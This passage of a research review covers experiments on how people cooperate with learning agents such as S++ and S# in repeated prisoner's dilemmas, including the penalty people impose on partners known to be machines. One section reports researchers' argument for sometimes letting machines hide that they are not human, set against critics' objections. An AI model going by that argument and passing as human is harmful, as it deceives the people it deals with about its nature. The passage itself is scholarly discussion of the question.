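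Other experiments also found that people exploit cooperative programs, though not everywhere. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States, whose choices came from an earlier study. Each person played one round with either a person or a program that cooperated as often as people did. In one of the two games, the second player moved only if the first had cooperated, and could then choose 70 points for each player or 100 for themselves and nothing for the partner. Distrust cannot explain a selfish choice here, because the second player already knows that the partner cooperated.

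In the United States, 75% of second players rewarded a cooperative person, but only 34% rewarded a cooperative program. The figures in Japan were 66% and 56%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the prisoner's dilemma, Americans cooperated with people in 49% of cases and with programs in 36%, while the Japanese rates were 41% and 42%. American participants reported feeling bad about exploiting people but not machines, whereas Japanese participants felt much the same about both. How much people exploit a cooperative learner may therefore depend on where they live.

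People may also cooperate more with a program that does not always cooperate. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people cooperated about as much with language-model agents built to be fair as with other people, but less with agents built to be cooperative.

### Two copies of the learner

Blonski and colleagues also simulated the learner playing against its copy. They report that the risk threshold predicted the result with nearly 100% accuracy, so the copies almost always cooperated at δ = 0.85 and almost never did at the lower values. The copies had trained against the imitator, not against each other, so this result does not show that two agents would learn to cooperate with each other.

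The table compares the percentage of matches that opened with mutual cooperation. The figures for human pairs are based on the assumption that strangers choose their first moves independently, and those for agent pairs follow from the learner's opening move.

| δ | Human pairs | Mixed pairs with the learner | Agent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 59 | 57 | 100 |

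Below the threshold, neither mixed pairs nor agent pairs opened with mutual cooperation. Two copies that always defect earn 40 points each, while people paired with the learner earned about 37 and the learner earned 45 to 47. Replacing one copy with a person therefore adds some cooperation, but it is one-sided and benefits only the learner.

At δ = 0.85, agent pairs opened with mutual cooperation far more often than mixed pairs did. The researchers do not report how long the copies kept cooperating. In the experiment with people, the agent defected in only about 6% of the rounds in which the person cooperated. If it responds to a copy in the same way, two copies would cooperate in most rounds.

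This affects the researchers' conclusion that a person who faces the learner at δ = 0.85 earns more by deciding personally than by delegating to the same algorithm. People did earn far more than the learner they played against. But someone who delegates would be using one copy against another, and two copies that always cooperated would earn 90 points each, slightly more than the 87 that people averaged.

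### From the first round to the rest of the match

Which program drew more cooperation from people depends on the measure. At δ = 0.85, people cooperated in the first round less often with the learner (57%) than with the imitator (65%). But across all rounds, they cooperated slightly more often with the learner (54% of choices) than with the imitator (50%). First-round cooperation, the researchers' main measure, does not capture the effect of the learner's forgiveness later in the match.

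Blonski and colleagues do not report how long cooperation lasted, but comparing first rounds with all rounds gives a rough check at δ = 0.85. In mixed pairs with the learner, both players cooperated in 57% of first rounds and about 51% of all rounds. In human pairs, the figures were about 59% and 54%. These small declines suggest that cooperation lasted about equally well in the two kinds of pair. However, the declines could also be small if cooperation broke down often but many pairs returned to it, which is especially likely with a forgiving learner.

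Many matches at δ = 0.85 also end before cooperation can break down. The researchers had planned to test two values of δ above the risk threshold but tested only one. A higher value would have produced longer matches, in which people might have learned to cooperate steadily with the learner or found more opportunities to exploit it.

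## S#, a learning agent that exchanges messages with its partner

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, tested S# (pronounced "S sharp"), an agent that keeps learning during the match, whereas Blonski and colleagues' agent had stopped learning before its matches began. S# also exchanges messages with its partner. These messages are cheap talk, which means that they are not binding and do not directly affect payoffs. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues observed human pairs, mixed pairs and agent pairs in the same games. They counted the pairs that kept cooperating once they had started, while Blonski and colleagues did not measure how long cooperation lasted.

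S# consists of an older program, S++, and a system for sending and using messages. When the rules don't allow messages, S# is identical to S++.

### The contest that S++ won

Crandall and colleagues first looked for the program that did best with other programs. They compared 25 algorithms, including Q-learning, win-stay, lose-shift and generous tit-for-tat, which forgives some defections. The algorithms played games from a catalogue of 144 types, one of which is the prisoner's dilemma. In every type, each player has two moves and ranks the four outcomes from best to worst.

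The researchers ranked the algorithms on six measures:

- average payoff over all games and partners
- the share of partners against which an algorithm earned more than any other entrant
- its worst result relative to the other entrants
- how widely it spread over 10,000 generations of simulated evolution
- its results in two kinds of elimination tournament (two measures)

The table gives the range of each algorithm's ranks across the six measures, where 1 is best and 25 is worst.

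| Algorithm | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds | 50,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1–2 | 1 | 1–2 |
| Model-based reinforcement learner | 5–11 | 4–11 | 7–14 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 8–11 | 8–16 | 20–23 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 9–12 | 16–20 | 24–25 |
| Q-learning | 17–19 | 17–20 | 4–7 |

Q-learning did well only in the longest matches because it learns slowly. Generous tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift fell behind as matches got longer because they do not adapt to their partners, although both do well in prisoner's dilemmas. The organisers had an interest in the result because one of them, Crandall, had designed the winner, S++. But they used the whole catalogue of games rather than a selection that might have suited it.

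S++ also learns fast enough to play with people. In *Learning in Repeated Games*, Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues (2014) had eight learning algorithms play a prisoner's dilemma against their own copies. Within 100 rounds, only S++ had settled on mutual cooperation. Two others had settled on mutual defection, and the remaining five were still earning about as much as random play would have earned. Barfuss and Meylahn's agents needed at least 100,000 rounds to reach high levels of cooperation.

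### How S++ chooses a strategy

S++ is fast because it prepares a set of strategies, called "experts", from the payoff table before the match. During the match, it only has to learn which of them to follow.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs in the proportions T = 100, R = 60, P = 20 and S = 0. S++ begins by listing compromises that the two players could agree on. They could both cooperate in every round, for 60 points each. They could also alternate between mutual cooperation and a round in which only the partner cooperates, which gives S++ an average of 80 points and the partner 30. The partner might accept this unequal deal because mutual defection would give it only 20.

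S++ selects five compromises that range from fair to one-sided, and builds two strategies around each. One, a "follower", plays its part in the compromise whatever the partner does. If the compromise is mutual cooperation, the follower always cooperates. The other, a "trigger strategy", also plays its part but punishes a partner who departs from the compromise for profit. The punishment lasts until the partner has earned less since the departure than it would have by keeping to the compromise.

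Suppose the compromise is mutual cooperation and the partner defects once, earning 100 points instead of 60. S++ then defects. If the partner keeps defecting, its total is 120 points after one round of punishment, the same as from cooperating throughout. After two rounds its total is 140 instead of 180, and S++ returns to cooperation. If the partner instead cooperates during the first round of punishment, its total is 100 instead of 120, and the punishment ends after that round. This makes defection unprofitable but lets cooperation resume, whereas grim trigger would end cooperation for good.

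Three more strategies bring the total to 13. One is a reinforcement learner that estimates how the partner responds to each outcome of the last round and calculates the best reply. Against a partner who always cooperates, it soon learns to always defect. The other two are defensive, and one of them secures the highest payoff a player can guarantee, which in the prisoner's dilemma means always defecting.

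To choose between the strategies, S++ uses aspiration learning. It keeps an aspiration level, α, which is the average payoff per round that it currently treats as achievable, and repeats four steps:

1. It estimates the potential of each strategy, meaning the most that the strategy could be expected to earn per round.
2. It sets aside every strategy whose potential is below α.
3. It picks one of the remaining strategies by a "satisficing" rule, which looks for a strategy that is good enough rather than the best one.
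4. It follows that strategy for m rounds and then updates its aspiration level.

The update is

α ← λᵐα + (1 − λᵐ)R̄,

where R̄ is the average payoff over those m rounds and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the aspiration level changes. (Crandall and colleagues call λ the learning rate, but a higher λ means slower change.)

For example, let λ = 0.9 and m = 2, so that λᵐ = 0.81, and let α start at 80. Mutual cooperation has a potential of only 60, so S++ sets it aside and tries for the unequal deal. The partner refuses, and both players defect for four rounds.

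| Rounds played | Average payoff in the last two rounds | New aspiration level | Is mutual cooperation good enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 80.0 | No |
| 2 | 20 | 0.81 × 80.0 + 0.19 × 20 = 68.6 | No |
| 4 | 20 | 0.81 × 68.6 + 0.19 × 20 = 59.4 | Yes |
| 6 | 60 | 0.81 × 59.4 + 0.19 × 60 = 59.5 | Yes |

After four rounds, the aspiration level α has fallen below 60, so S++ can choose a strategy based on mutual cooperation. If the partner cooperates too, α rises towards 60 but never passes it, so S++ remains satisfied. The unequal deal would still give S++ a higher payoff if the partner accepted it, but a satisficing agent does not need to test this. S++ also does not make the random exploratory moves that often disrupt cooperation between Q-learning agents.

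The contest also included simpler algorithms related to S++, and their results suggest that both the strategies and the way of choosing between them matter. S++ had an average rank of 1.2. A version with simpler strategies averaged 6.1, and one that did not set aside strategies with low potential averaged 6.4. An algorithm with the richer strategies that chose between them by ε-greedy exploration averaged 9.1.

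### Sending and using messages

In a game with cheap talk, each player can send messages before every round and sees the partner's messages only after sending its own. The players choose from a fixed list of 19 messages, according to the 2017 preprint of *Cooperating with Machines* by Crandall, Oudah and colleagues.

S# generates its messages from the strategy it is following. With a trigger strategy, for instance, it starts by proposing a plan and threatening to punish any departure from it. It sends praise if the partner keeps to the plan and a complaint if not. If the partner has profited from a defection, S# announces that it will punish the partner, sends messages expressing pleasure at the partner's losses during the punishment, and then sends a message of forgiveness. Because the messages describe what the program is about to do, S# usually does what it said it would. It stops sending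 messages if the partner repeatedly ignores its proposals.

S# also uses the partner's messages to narrow its choice of strategy. When the partner proposes a plan, S# considers only strategies that fit the plan and have a potential of at least α. If there are none, it chooses as S++ would.

In the example above, a proposal to cooperate would have no effect before the first round, when α is 80. After four rounds, α is 59.4, and the same proposal would lead S# to drop the unequal deal and choose a strategy based on mutual cooperation. Without the message, it might have kept trying for the unequal deal. A partner could abuse this by proposing cooperation and then defecting, so S# gives less weight to proposals from a partner who has not honored earlier ones.

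### People and S++ without messages

In their first experiment with people, Crandall and colleagues paired participants with each other, with S++ and with the model-based reinforcement learner from the contest. S++ learned to cooperate with a copy of itself, but S++ and a person reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds. Human pairs did not cooperate consistently either, and according to the preprint, S++ cooperated with people about as often as people cooperated with each other.

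Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues describe what appears to be the same experiment. They recruited 58 people, almost all graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Participants played four games of 50 to 57 rounds without knowing when a game would end or whether the partner was a person, and earned between $5 and $15 depending on their payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, pairs of S++ agents clearly earned more than human pairs. When the partner was a person, S++ and people earned about the same on average over the four games, and the model-based learner earned less.

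The 30% figure is an average over all four games, only one of which was a prisoner's dilemma. In the other games, Crandall and colleagues defined mutual cooperation as the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of the two players' gains over what each could guarantee alone. With the payoffs above, each player gains 40 points over the guaranteed 20 if both always cooperate, and the product is 1,600. If they take turns exploiting each other, each averages 50 points, a gain of 30, and the product is 900. In some other games, the cooperative solution is to take turns, and two strangers may find it harder to settle on that without communicating.

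The low rate for human pairs is still surprising. The prisoner's dilemma in this experiment had a risk threshold of 0.60, almost the same as in Kasberger and colleagues' games with R = 40. Participants in those games cooperated in 69% of choices in their first match at δ = 0.95, and matches in this experiment were longer on average. The mix of games may explain much of the difference, and so may the use of mutual cooperation rates instead of individual choices. But if the participants in this experiment were unusually uncooperative, S++ could match them more easily.

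### What messages added

The final experiment had 66 volunteers and used three games: the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and the Alternator Game. *How AI Wins Friends and Influences People in Repeated Games* (Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues, 2018) lists payoffs for games with the same names used in a follow-up.

| Game | Payoffs | Mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T = 100, R = 60, P = 20, S = 0 | Both cooperate, for 60 points each |
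| Chicken | 84 each if both give way; 100 and 33 if only one does; 0 if neither does | Both give way, for 84 points each |
| Alternator Game | Three moves each; the best outcome for one player gives 100 to that player and 40 to the other | The players take turns getting 100, for an average of 70 each |

Participants played with each other or with S#, on a computer that hid the partner's identity. The researchers also paired two copies of S#. All three kinds of pair played some matches in which they could send messages and some in which they could not.

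Without messages, pairs of people and pairs made up of a person and S# rarely cooperated. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation in both kinds of pair. Two copies of S# cooperated about as often without messages as the other pairs did with messages. When the two copies could exchange messages, they cooperated far more consistently than any pair that included a person.

*Let's make a deal*, a news article from Crandall's university, BYU, reports that machines trained to cooperate outperform people, which is true when the machines play with each other. When S# played with people, Crandall and colleagues conclude only that it was at least as effective as a human partner, so replacing one person in a human pair with S# did not bring mutual cooperation close to the level reached by two agents.

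The researchers counted the rounds each pair needed to reach two rounds of mutual cooperation in a row. Messages reduced that number for both people and S#, which helps explain why messages worked. Players who can propose a plan do not have to convey it through several moves that lower their payoff.

Sending messages may help even if the agent ignores the replies. In another experiment, players took turns picking blocks from a set of nine until each had three, and scored points for valid combinations. The players could settle for 18 points each in every round, or take turns getting 40 and 10, for an average of 25 each. When paired with people, an early version of S# that sent messages but did not use its partner's messages earned substantially more than it did when it was silent.

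S# sent more threats and expressions of hatred than people did, and less praise. Participants still rated S# and human partners about equally for intelligence, clarity of intentions and usefulness of communication, and they thought S# was human about as often as they thought real people were.

Oudah and colleagues then tested whether a different tone would work better. They had 96 people play four games with agents that used one of two methods for choosing strategies and one of four communication styles. One style was polite and encouraging, one belittled the partner, one stated facts without emotion, and one used the partner's messages but sent none. The most successful agents learned an effective strategy quickly, communicated politely and explained what they were doing. Agents that lacked any of these features were less successful at getting people to cooperate and want to play again.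 The experiment included only mixed pairs, so it does not show whether the same tone would have helped two people or two agents.

Messages do not always increase cooperation. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Aréchar, Dreber and colleagues studied human pairs in repeated games in which players sometimes made moves they did not intend. Messages increased cooperation when the payoffs made cooperating more rewarding, but at first reduced it when the payoffs made cooperating less rewarding. Crandall and colleagues' finding that messages doubled mutual cooperation may therefore depend on their choice of games.

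### How long cooperation lasted

Crandall and colleagues measured how durable cooperation was by taking the pairs that had reached two consecutive rounds of mutual cooperation and calculating the share that never departed from it afterwards. Once mutual cooperation was established, S# typically kept to it, a tendency the researchers call "loyalty", while many people did not. People almost always lost points by leaving, so most of these departures were not successful attempts at exploitation.

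If S# rarely stops cooperating and people often do, cooperation should last longer in mixed pairs than in human pairs, since only one of the two players is likely to end it. Suppose that each person has a 50% chance of stopping during the match, whoever the partner is, and that S# never stops. Cooperation would then survive in 25% of human pairs, 50% of mixed pairs and all agent pairs. These numbers are only an illustration, and the advantage of mixed pairs would shrink if people were more likely to stop cooperating with S# than with each other. If mixed pairs also took longer to start cooperating, their mutual cooperation rate could be no higher than that of human pairs.

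The durability measure has two weaknesses. It treats a one-round lapse the same as a permanent end to cooperation, even though S#'s trigger strategies return to cooperation after a punishment. It also gives pairs that start cooperating early more time to fail. With a 2% chance of a lapse in each round, 82% of pairs would get through ten more rounds without one, but only 39% would get through 47. If agent pairs with messages started sooner, they were at a disadvantage on this measure, which makes their durability more impressive.

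Two consecutive rounds of mutual cooperation is also a low threshold for the starting point. Two players who move at random in the prisoner's dilemma both cooperate in a quarter of rounds, and they need only 20 rounds on average to do so twice in a row. Some human pairs may therefore have reached the threshold by chance and then been counted as leaving a pattern of cooperation that they had never agreed on. This is more likely in the matches without messages.

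The sample was also small. The measures of speed and durability used 36 pairings for each kind of pair that included a person, and 50 simulated pairings per game for two copies of S#. A percentage based on 36 pairings has a margin of error of up to about plus or minus 16 points, which is precise enough to detect a large advantage for agent pairs but not a modest difference between human pairs and mixed pairs. The results also pool three games, and loyalty in the Alternator Game means continuing to take turns rather than resisting the temptation to defect.

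The other reason human pairs did worse than agent pairs was that a sizeable share of participants broke their promises. Crandall and colleagues estimated that human pairs could have cooperated nearly as much as pairs of S# agents if everyone had kept their word and never abandoned cooperation once it was established, with all their other behaviour unchanged.

In the preprint, Crandall and colleagues wrote that human pairs "would" have done nearly as well, and in the published article they changed this to "could" and added the condition about other behaviour. The more cautious wording is appropriate, because people might respond to a partner who never broke a promise by trusting them sooner or by taking advantage of them. The estimate does suggest that people in these games had more trouble being reliable than finding a good compromise.

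### What the designers supplied

S# learns during the match, but its designers gave it trigger strategies that punish defection and reward cooperation, so it only has to find out which compromise its partner will accept. Simpler learners, such as policy-gradient or Q-learning agents, have to discover through their own payoffs that punishing and rewarding in this way can be worthwhile. The success of two S# copies therefore does not contradict the evidence that independent learners often end in mutual defection.

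This design also requires information that many agents would not have. S# needs both players' payoffs to work out the compromises, and it needs a record of the partner's actions to punish a departure from them. Crandall and colleagues tested people with S# or its earlier versions in only five games, all with two players. They leave games with more players, hidden information or payoffs that change from round to round to future work.

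Because messages came from a fixed list, S# could match each proposal to a strategy without interpreting ordinary language. The list also prevented people from making vague promises or negotiating in their own words, as they can in free-form chat with a language model.

The experiment hid the partner's identity, so it also left out the reluctance to cooperate with a known machine that Blonski and colleagues observed. S++ later lost its advantage over human partners in a prisoner's dilemma when people learned that it was a machine.

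## What changes when people are told that the partner is a machine

People tend to cooperate less with a partner they know or believe is a machine, a drop researchers call the machine penalty. With Blonski and colleagues' imitator, the penalty was 11 to 23 percentage points in the first round, but the imitator was an imperfect copy of a person, and everyone who played it knew it was a program. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) separated what the partner does from what people believe it is by giving some participants false information about what they were playing with.

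### Four combinations of partner and label

The researchers recruited 698 people in the United States and Canada through MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with one partner, either another person or the learning agent S++. About half were told truthfully whether their partner was a person or a machine, and the rest were told the opposite. The experiment included human pairs and mixed pairs, but the researchers studied agent pairs only in simulation.

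| Actual partner | What the researchers told participants | Participants | Estimated cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 170 | 46% |
| Person | Bot | 180 | 36% |
| S++ | Person | 160 | 51% |
| S++ | Bot | 188 | 41% |

Overall, people cooperated in 46% of choices with S++ and 41% with a person, and the researchers estimated that disclosing that S++ was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points. The last column is a rough calculation from these three figures, assuming that the label made the same difference when the partner was a person.

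Comparing groups whose partners differ only in label isolates the effect of belief from the effect of how the partner played, which can be measured by comparing different partners under the same label. S++ drew more cooperation than a person did when both were labeled "person", but less when both were openly identified.

After the first round, the label's effect is still partly mixed with the effect of the partner's moves, because partners react. Someone who defects against a supposed bot may provoke defection in return and so cooperate even less. The researchers therefore also compared people whose partners had made the same moves so far. In the first round, the label made no clear difference. In the second, the odds of cooperating (the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of defecting) were about 1.6 times as high with a supposed person as with a supposed bot, and in the third about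 1.5 times. The odds in the second round were about 2.7 times as high if the partner had cooperated in the first, so people responded more strongly to the partner's move than to the label.

S++ has an aspiration level, which is the average payoff it treats as achievable. This level started at 3 points, the payoff for mutual cooperation. It fell as people defected, and fell further when they knew they were playing a bot. A lower aspiration level makes S++ less likely to attempt mutual cooperation, so people who expected little from the bot may have made it less cooperative.

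### Whether experience wore down the prejudice

Throughout the 50 rounds, people cooperated less when told their partner was a bot than when told it was a person, and the researchers found no sign that the label's effect changed over time. Cooperation changed because of how the partner actually behaved. It declined during the match with human partners but stayed roughly level with S++. By the end, people cooperated about as much with an openly identified S++ as with an openly identified person, but only because cooperation between people had fallen.

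As a possible remedy, the researchers told another 190 participants that their partner was a bot and that, according to the data, people do better if they treat the bot like a human. These participants behaved much like those who were not given this advice. Talal Rahwan, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that people "just stuck to their prejudice" whatever the algorithm did.

Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, held the partner's strategy fixed. In two experiments, 4,171 Americans played ten rounds with a program that the researchers described as either a bot or a person. The program always cooperated, always defected, moved at random or played tit-for-tat. After controlling for the program's strategy, people who had not yet defected were about 1.5 times as likely to do so in a given round if they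 thought they were playing a bot. This is close to a measure of durability, but it counts how long a person went without defecting, whether or not the partner was cooperating. When the program always cooperated, the gap between the two labels grew over the ten rounds.

Experience can overcome people's initial reluctance to choose machine partners if they are able to compare partners. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 975 people chose partners from a group of humans and language-model bots. The bots were more generous than the humans. When the bots were identified, people were at first less likely to choose them, but over time the bots became more popular than the humans because people could learn how each type behaved. Participants who did not know which partners were bots attributed the bots'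 behaviour to humans and vice versa. In the S++ experiment, each person had only one partner, so they could not make this comparison.

### Distrust or exploitation

People might defect against a machine because they expect it to defect, or because they mind exploiting it less than they would mind exploiting a person. Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Exploiting the machine*, a study at the Universitat Jaume I in Spain that recorded both what participants expected and what they did. In single-round games, people cooperated as readily with an artificial agent as with a person. In repeated games of fixed length, they cooperated less with the agent. When they expected their partner to cooperate, they were more likely to defect against an agent than against a person, a difference that distrust cannot explain.

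A broader review, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern across 162 studies in which human and artificial partners performed equally well. People behaved less generously towards the artificial partners but generally trusted them about as much as the human ones. The S++ experiment is also consistent with this, since distrust should already show in the first move, where the label made no clear difference. However, Karpus and colleagues' American participants cooperated less with programs in a one-round game, so the drop in cooperation does not always take time to appear.

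### Who receives the machine's earnings

Exploiting a machine may seem harmless if nobody loses money. Von Schenk and colleagues tested this with 1,198 participants, of whom 899 made decisions and the rest only received money. The decision-makers each chose 30 times between a selfish and a more generous division of money. In one version, the partner was passive. In the other, the partner first decided whether to let the participant choose, and that decision could be kind or unkind. Neither version was a prisoner's dilemma, and participants could not gain later by being generous now.

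| Partner | Who receives the partner's earnings | Generous choices |
|---|---|---|
| Person | That person | 29.9% |
| Machine | Another participant | 24.3% |
| Machine | The programmer | 23.5% |
| Machine | No information | 14.5% |
| Machine | The machine | 13.4% |
| Machine | Nobody | 9.4% |

People who played with a machine and knew nothing about its earnings made 15.5 percentage points fewer generous choices than people with a human partner. Telling them that another participant would receive the machine's earnings closed almost two-thirds of that gap. It also restored reciprocity, since people rewarded a kind move by the machine only if a person received its earnings.

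Participants who were not told who received the machine's earnings seem to have resolved the uncertainty in their own favour. Afterwards, 42% of them said that nobody got the money, compared with only 18% of people who read the same instructions but had no decisions to make. Of the 160 earlier experiments that the researchers examined, 132 told participants nothing about the machine's earnings. Some of the penalty in those experiments may come from a convenient assumption that exploiting the machine hurts nobody.

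Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found that people exploited artificial agents even though the agents acted on behalf of a human. This is compatible with the finding by von Schenk and colleagues that a human beneficiary makes the penalty smaller without removing it. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues compared their agents only with people, so their experiment shows that a beneficiary does not remove the penalty, but not whether it makes the penalty smaller. Von Schenk and colleagues could test this because they also included machines that earned money for no one.

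A third experiment is harder to fit with the others. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), groups of three divided 12 points by majority agreement over ten rounds. All 2,234 participants were people, but each saw the others labelled "Human" or "AI". In groups with both labels, players labelled "AI" earned about 18% less, and the gap did not clearly change over the rounds. The Human label was worth £0.160 a round when the researchers described the AI players as independent agents and £0.148 when they described them as acting for a person. This difference is tiny, although the data do not quite rule out a modest effect of the description.

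One possible reason is that these instructions only implied that a person would benefit, while von Schenk and colleagues stated outright who got the money. Bargaining may also limit generosity, because a player who gives more to one opponent has less to keep or to offer the other.

### Faces and emotions

People may also treat machines as outsiders. De Melo and Terada tested whether signs of belonging or goodwill would make people cooperate more with them in *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (2019). They had 468 people in the United States and 477 in Japan play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma for tickets in a $30 lottery. Every partner was the same program, which defected first and then played tit-for-tat, but the researchers described it as either a person or a machine. It had a virtual face typical of one of the two countries. Some faces showed joy after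 mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting the participant, some showed joy after exploiting the participant, and some stayed neutral.

When the partner had a face from the other country, participants cooperated in 41% of rounds if told it was a person and 34% if told it was a machine. When the face was from their own country, they cooperated in about 37% of rounds under either label. The researchers conclude that a shared culture can offset the bias against machines, but their figures only partly support this. Cooperation with machines was about 3 points higher for own-country faces, but cooperation with people was about 4 points lower, and that drop accounts for more than half of the closed gap.

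The partner's emotional expressions had a larger effect. Participants cooperated in about 45% of rounds when the face expressed cooperative emotions and 29% when it expressed competitive ones. When a partner with a foreign face expressed cooperative emotions, cooperation did not differ significantly between partners described as people and those described as machines.

The penalty also disappeared with the fair agents in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, even though participants knew the agents were programs. In *Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks*, identifying the bots made no significant difference to a group's average wealth or satisfaction, but the test included only 128 people in 32 networks and could have missed a modest effect.

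### Disclosure and the ranking of pairs

S++ has no equivalent of this prejudice because it chooses strategies based on payoffs and its partner's behaviour. Telling people that it is a machine can therefore lower cooperation in mixed pairs but does not affect pairs of agents. In 50 simulated matches between copies of S++, the aspiration level stayed far higher than in matches with people. Because that level follows the average payoff, the copies probably cooperated more with each other than S++ and people did. The researchers do not report the copies' cooperation rates.

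However, whether human pairs or mixed pairs cooperate more can depend on whether people are told that their partner is a machine, even when the agent is the same. On the estimates above, people cooperated in 51% of rounds with a concealed S++, 46% with a person they knew to be a person, and 41% with an openly identified S++. These rates cover only the people's choices, so the ranking by mutual cooperation could differ. Cooperation between people was also still declining relative to cooperation with S++, so in a longer match mixed pairs might have cooperated more than human pairs even when S++ was identified.

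The order in which people meet their partners can also distort the comparison. After the ten rounds with a program, Harrell and Traeger's participants played another ten with a real person. Those who had just played a supposed bot cooperated less with the new partner and defected sooner. In the first experiment they were also more likely to doubt that this partner was real, but the effect remained in the second experiment, where they were not. A study that puts the same people in mixed pairs first and human pairs second could therefore underestimate how well human pairs cooperate.

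Mixed pairs can also fail for reasons that are unrelated to prejudice and would remain even if people were told their partner was human. Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020), in *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, observed all three kinds of pair in the block-picking game used earlier to test S#. Without communication, none of the ten human pairs took turns getting the most valuable blocks, and most settled for a safer arrangement that earned less. Pairs of S# agents often did learn to take turns, while mixed pairs frequently failed to cooperate at all. The researchers attribute this partly to S#'s focus on high payoffs, which led it to pursue arrangements that people found too risky.

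Some programs also respond to their partner's identity. *Social Priors* (2026) describes language models that decided how much of $10 to send to another player. After ten exchanges in which the other player had reciprocated, models with antisocial training sent an average of $7.30 to a person described in general terms, but only $3.70 to someone described as a user of AI assistants. Pairs of language-model agents could therefore also be biased by their partners' identities.

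### Honesty about identity and its cost

The trade-off arose in practice when Google introduced Duplex, a voice assistant that books appointments by phone and imitates human hesitations. Critics called it deceitful and demanded that such machines identify themselves.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue for sometimes allowing concealment. A loss of ten percentage points may be small in one match, but it adds up if millions of people deal with machines every day. People bear part of that loss, since participants who cooperated more with S++ also tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.58, which does not prove that cooperating caused the higher earnings). The researchers compare concealment to holding orchestra auditions behind a screen so that prejudice cannot affect the choice. They note, however, that a screen makes an audition fairer to the musicians, whereas nobody owes fairness to a machine,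 and that hiding the machine may fail to respect the person it deals with.

Consent is also difficult to get, because a machine cannot ask someone for permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a machine. People would instead have to agree in advance to a general policy of letting machines deceive them in some situations. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, quoted by Nature Middle East (2019), would prefer that people have a right in most situations to know they are dealing with a machine, or at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. Cooperation rates also do not capture the benefits of contact with other people, which Mittelstadt warns are hard to measure and easy to lose in the pursuit of efficiency.

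Not telling people whether their partner is a machine is a possible compromise, since it avoids an outright lie. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), 73% of participants trusted a human partner and 62% trusted a partner they knew was an AI. When people did not know whether their partner was a human or an AI, the expected payoffs were the same as between humans. But this may work only while people assume that an unknown partner is probably human, and that assumption weakens as machines become more common.

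Honesty can also have practical advantages. Jiang and colleagues' bots could earn a good reputation only after people knew which partners were bots. Disclosure also need not cause the full ten-point drop if designers can truthfully say that a person receives the machine's earnings. However, Godazgar and colleagues' results suggest that a vague statement that the machine represents someone may not be enough.

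## Standard deep-learning agents playing with people

Standard deep reinforcement-learning agents use a neural network to choose moves or to estimate what each move is worth. They lack S#'s built-in strategies for rewarding and punishing a partner, and they are not trained against imitations of people, as Blonski and colleagues' learner was. Many learn only by playing against copies of themselves. Two experiments, from 2021 and 2022, paired such agents with people in social dilemmas. Both predate the language-model agents used in many recent experiments.

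### Three algorithms and two games

Schelble, Flathmann and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Human-AI Cooperation Through Game-Theory and Reinforcement Learning Models*, recruited 226 people through MTurk and paired each of them with one of three agents:

- A deep Q-network (DQN) is a Q-learning agent that uses a neural network instead of a table. It can learn from rounds that it played under an older policy.
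- A vanilla policy-gradient agent adjusts the probabilities of its moves directly.
- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a policy-gradient method that limits how far the policy can shift in one update.

The 226 participants each played three games of ten turns and received $1 for about ten minutes. Of these participants, 103 played the prisoner's dilemma and 123 played Hawk-Dove, in which cooperating means staying peaceful and defecting means attacking.

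| | Prisoner's dilemma | Hawk-Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1 each | 0 each |
| Only one cooperates | −3 for the cooperator, 0 for the defector | −1 for the cooperator, 1 for the defector |
| Both defect | −2 each | −2 each |

The games differ in the best reply to a defector. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player facing a defector gets −3 for cooperating and −2 for defecting. In Hawk-Dove, that player gets −1 for cooperating and −2 for defecting, so fear that the other player will defect is no reason to defect.

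Schelble and colleagues scored each turn from 1 to 4, with higher scores for more cooperation, and averaged them over all thirty turns. The median was 2.98 in Hawk-Dove and 2.7 in the prisoner's dilemma. Pairs with a DQN scored highest. Based on the test statistics, a randomly chosen DQN pair would outscore a randomly chosen PPO pair about 75% of the time and a vanilla policy-gradient pair about 71% of the time. PPO and vanilla policy-gradient pairs did not differ significantly.

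### What the 1-to-4 scale measures

A turn scored 1 if both players defected, 2 if only the agent cooperated, 3 if only the person cooperated, and 4 if both cooperated. The researchers say they scored the person's lone cooperation higher than the agent's because the agent's reward depended on "global performance", which already inclined it to cooperate. (They call the players A and B, but this explanation implies that A, whose lone cooperation scores 3, is the person.)

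A pair's average score therefore equals

1 + 2h + a,

where h is the share of turns in which the person cooperated and a is the share in which the agent did. The person's cooperation counts double. Two players who toss coins would average 2.5, not far below the prisoner's dilemma median. If people and agents cooperated equally often, the two medians would correspond to cooperation in about 57% and 66% of choices.

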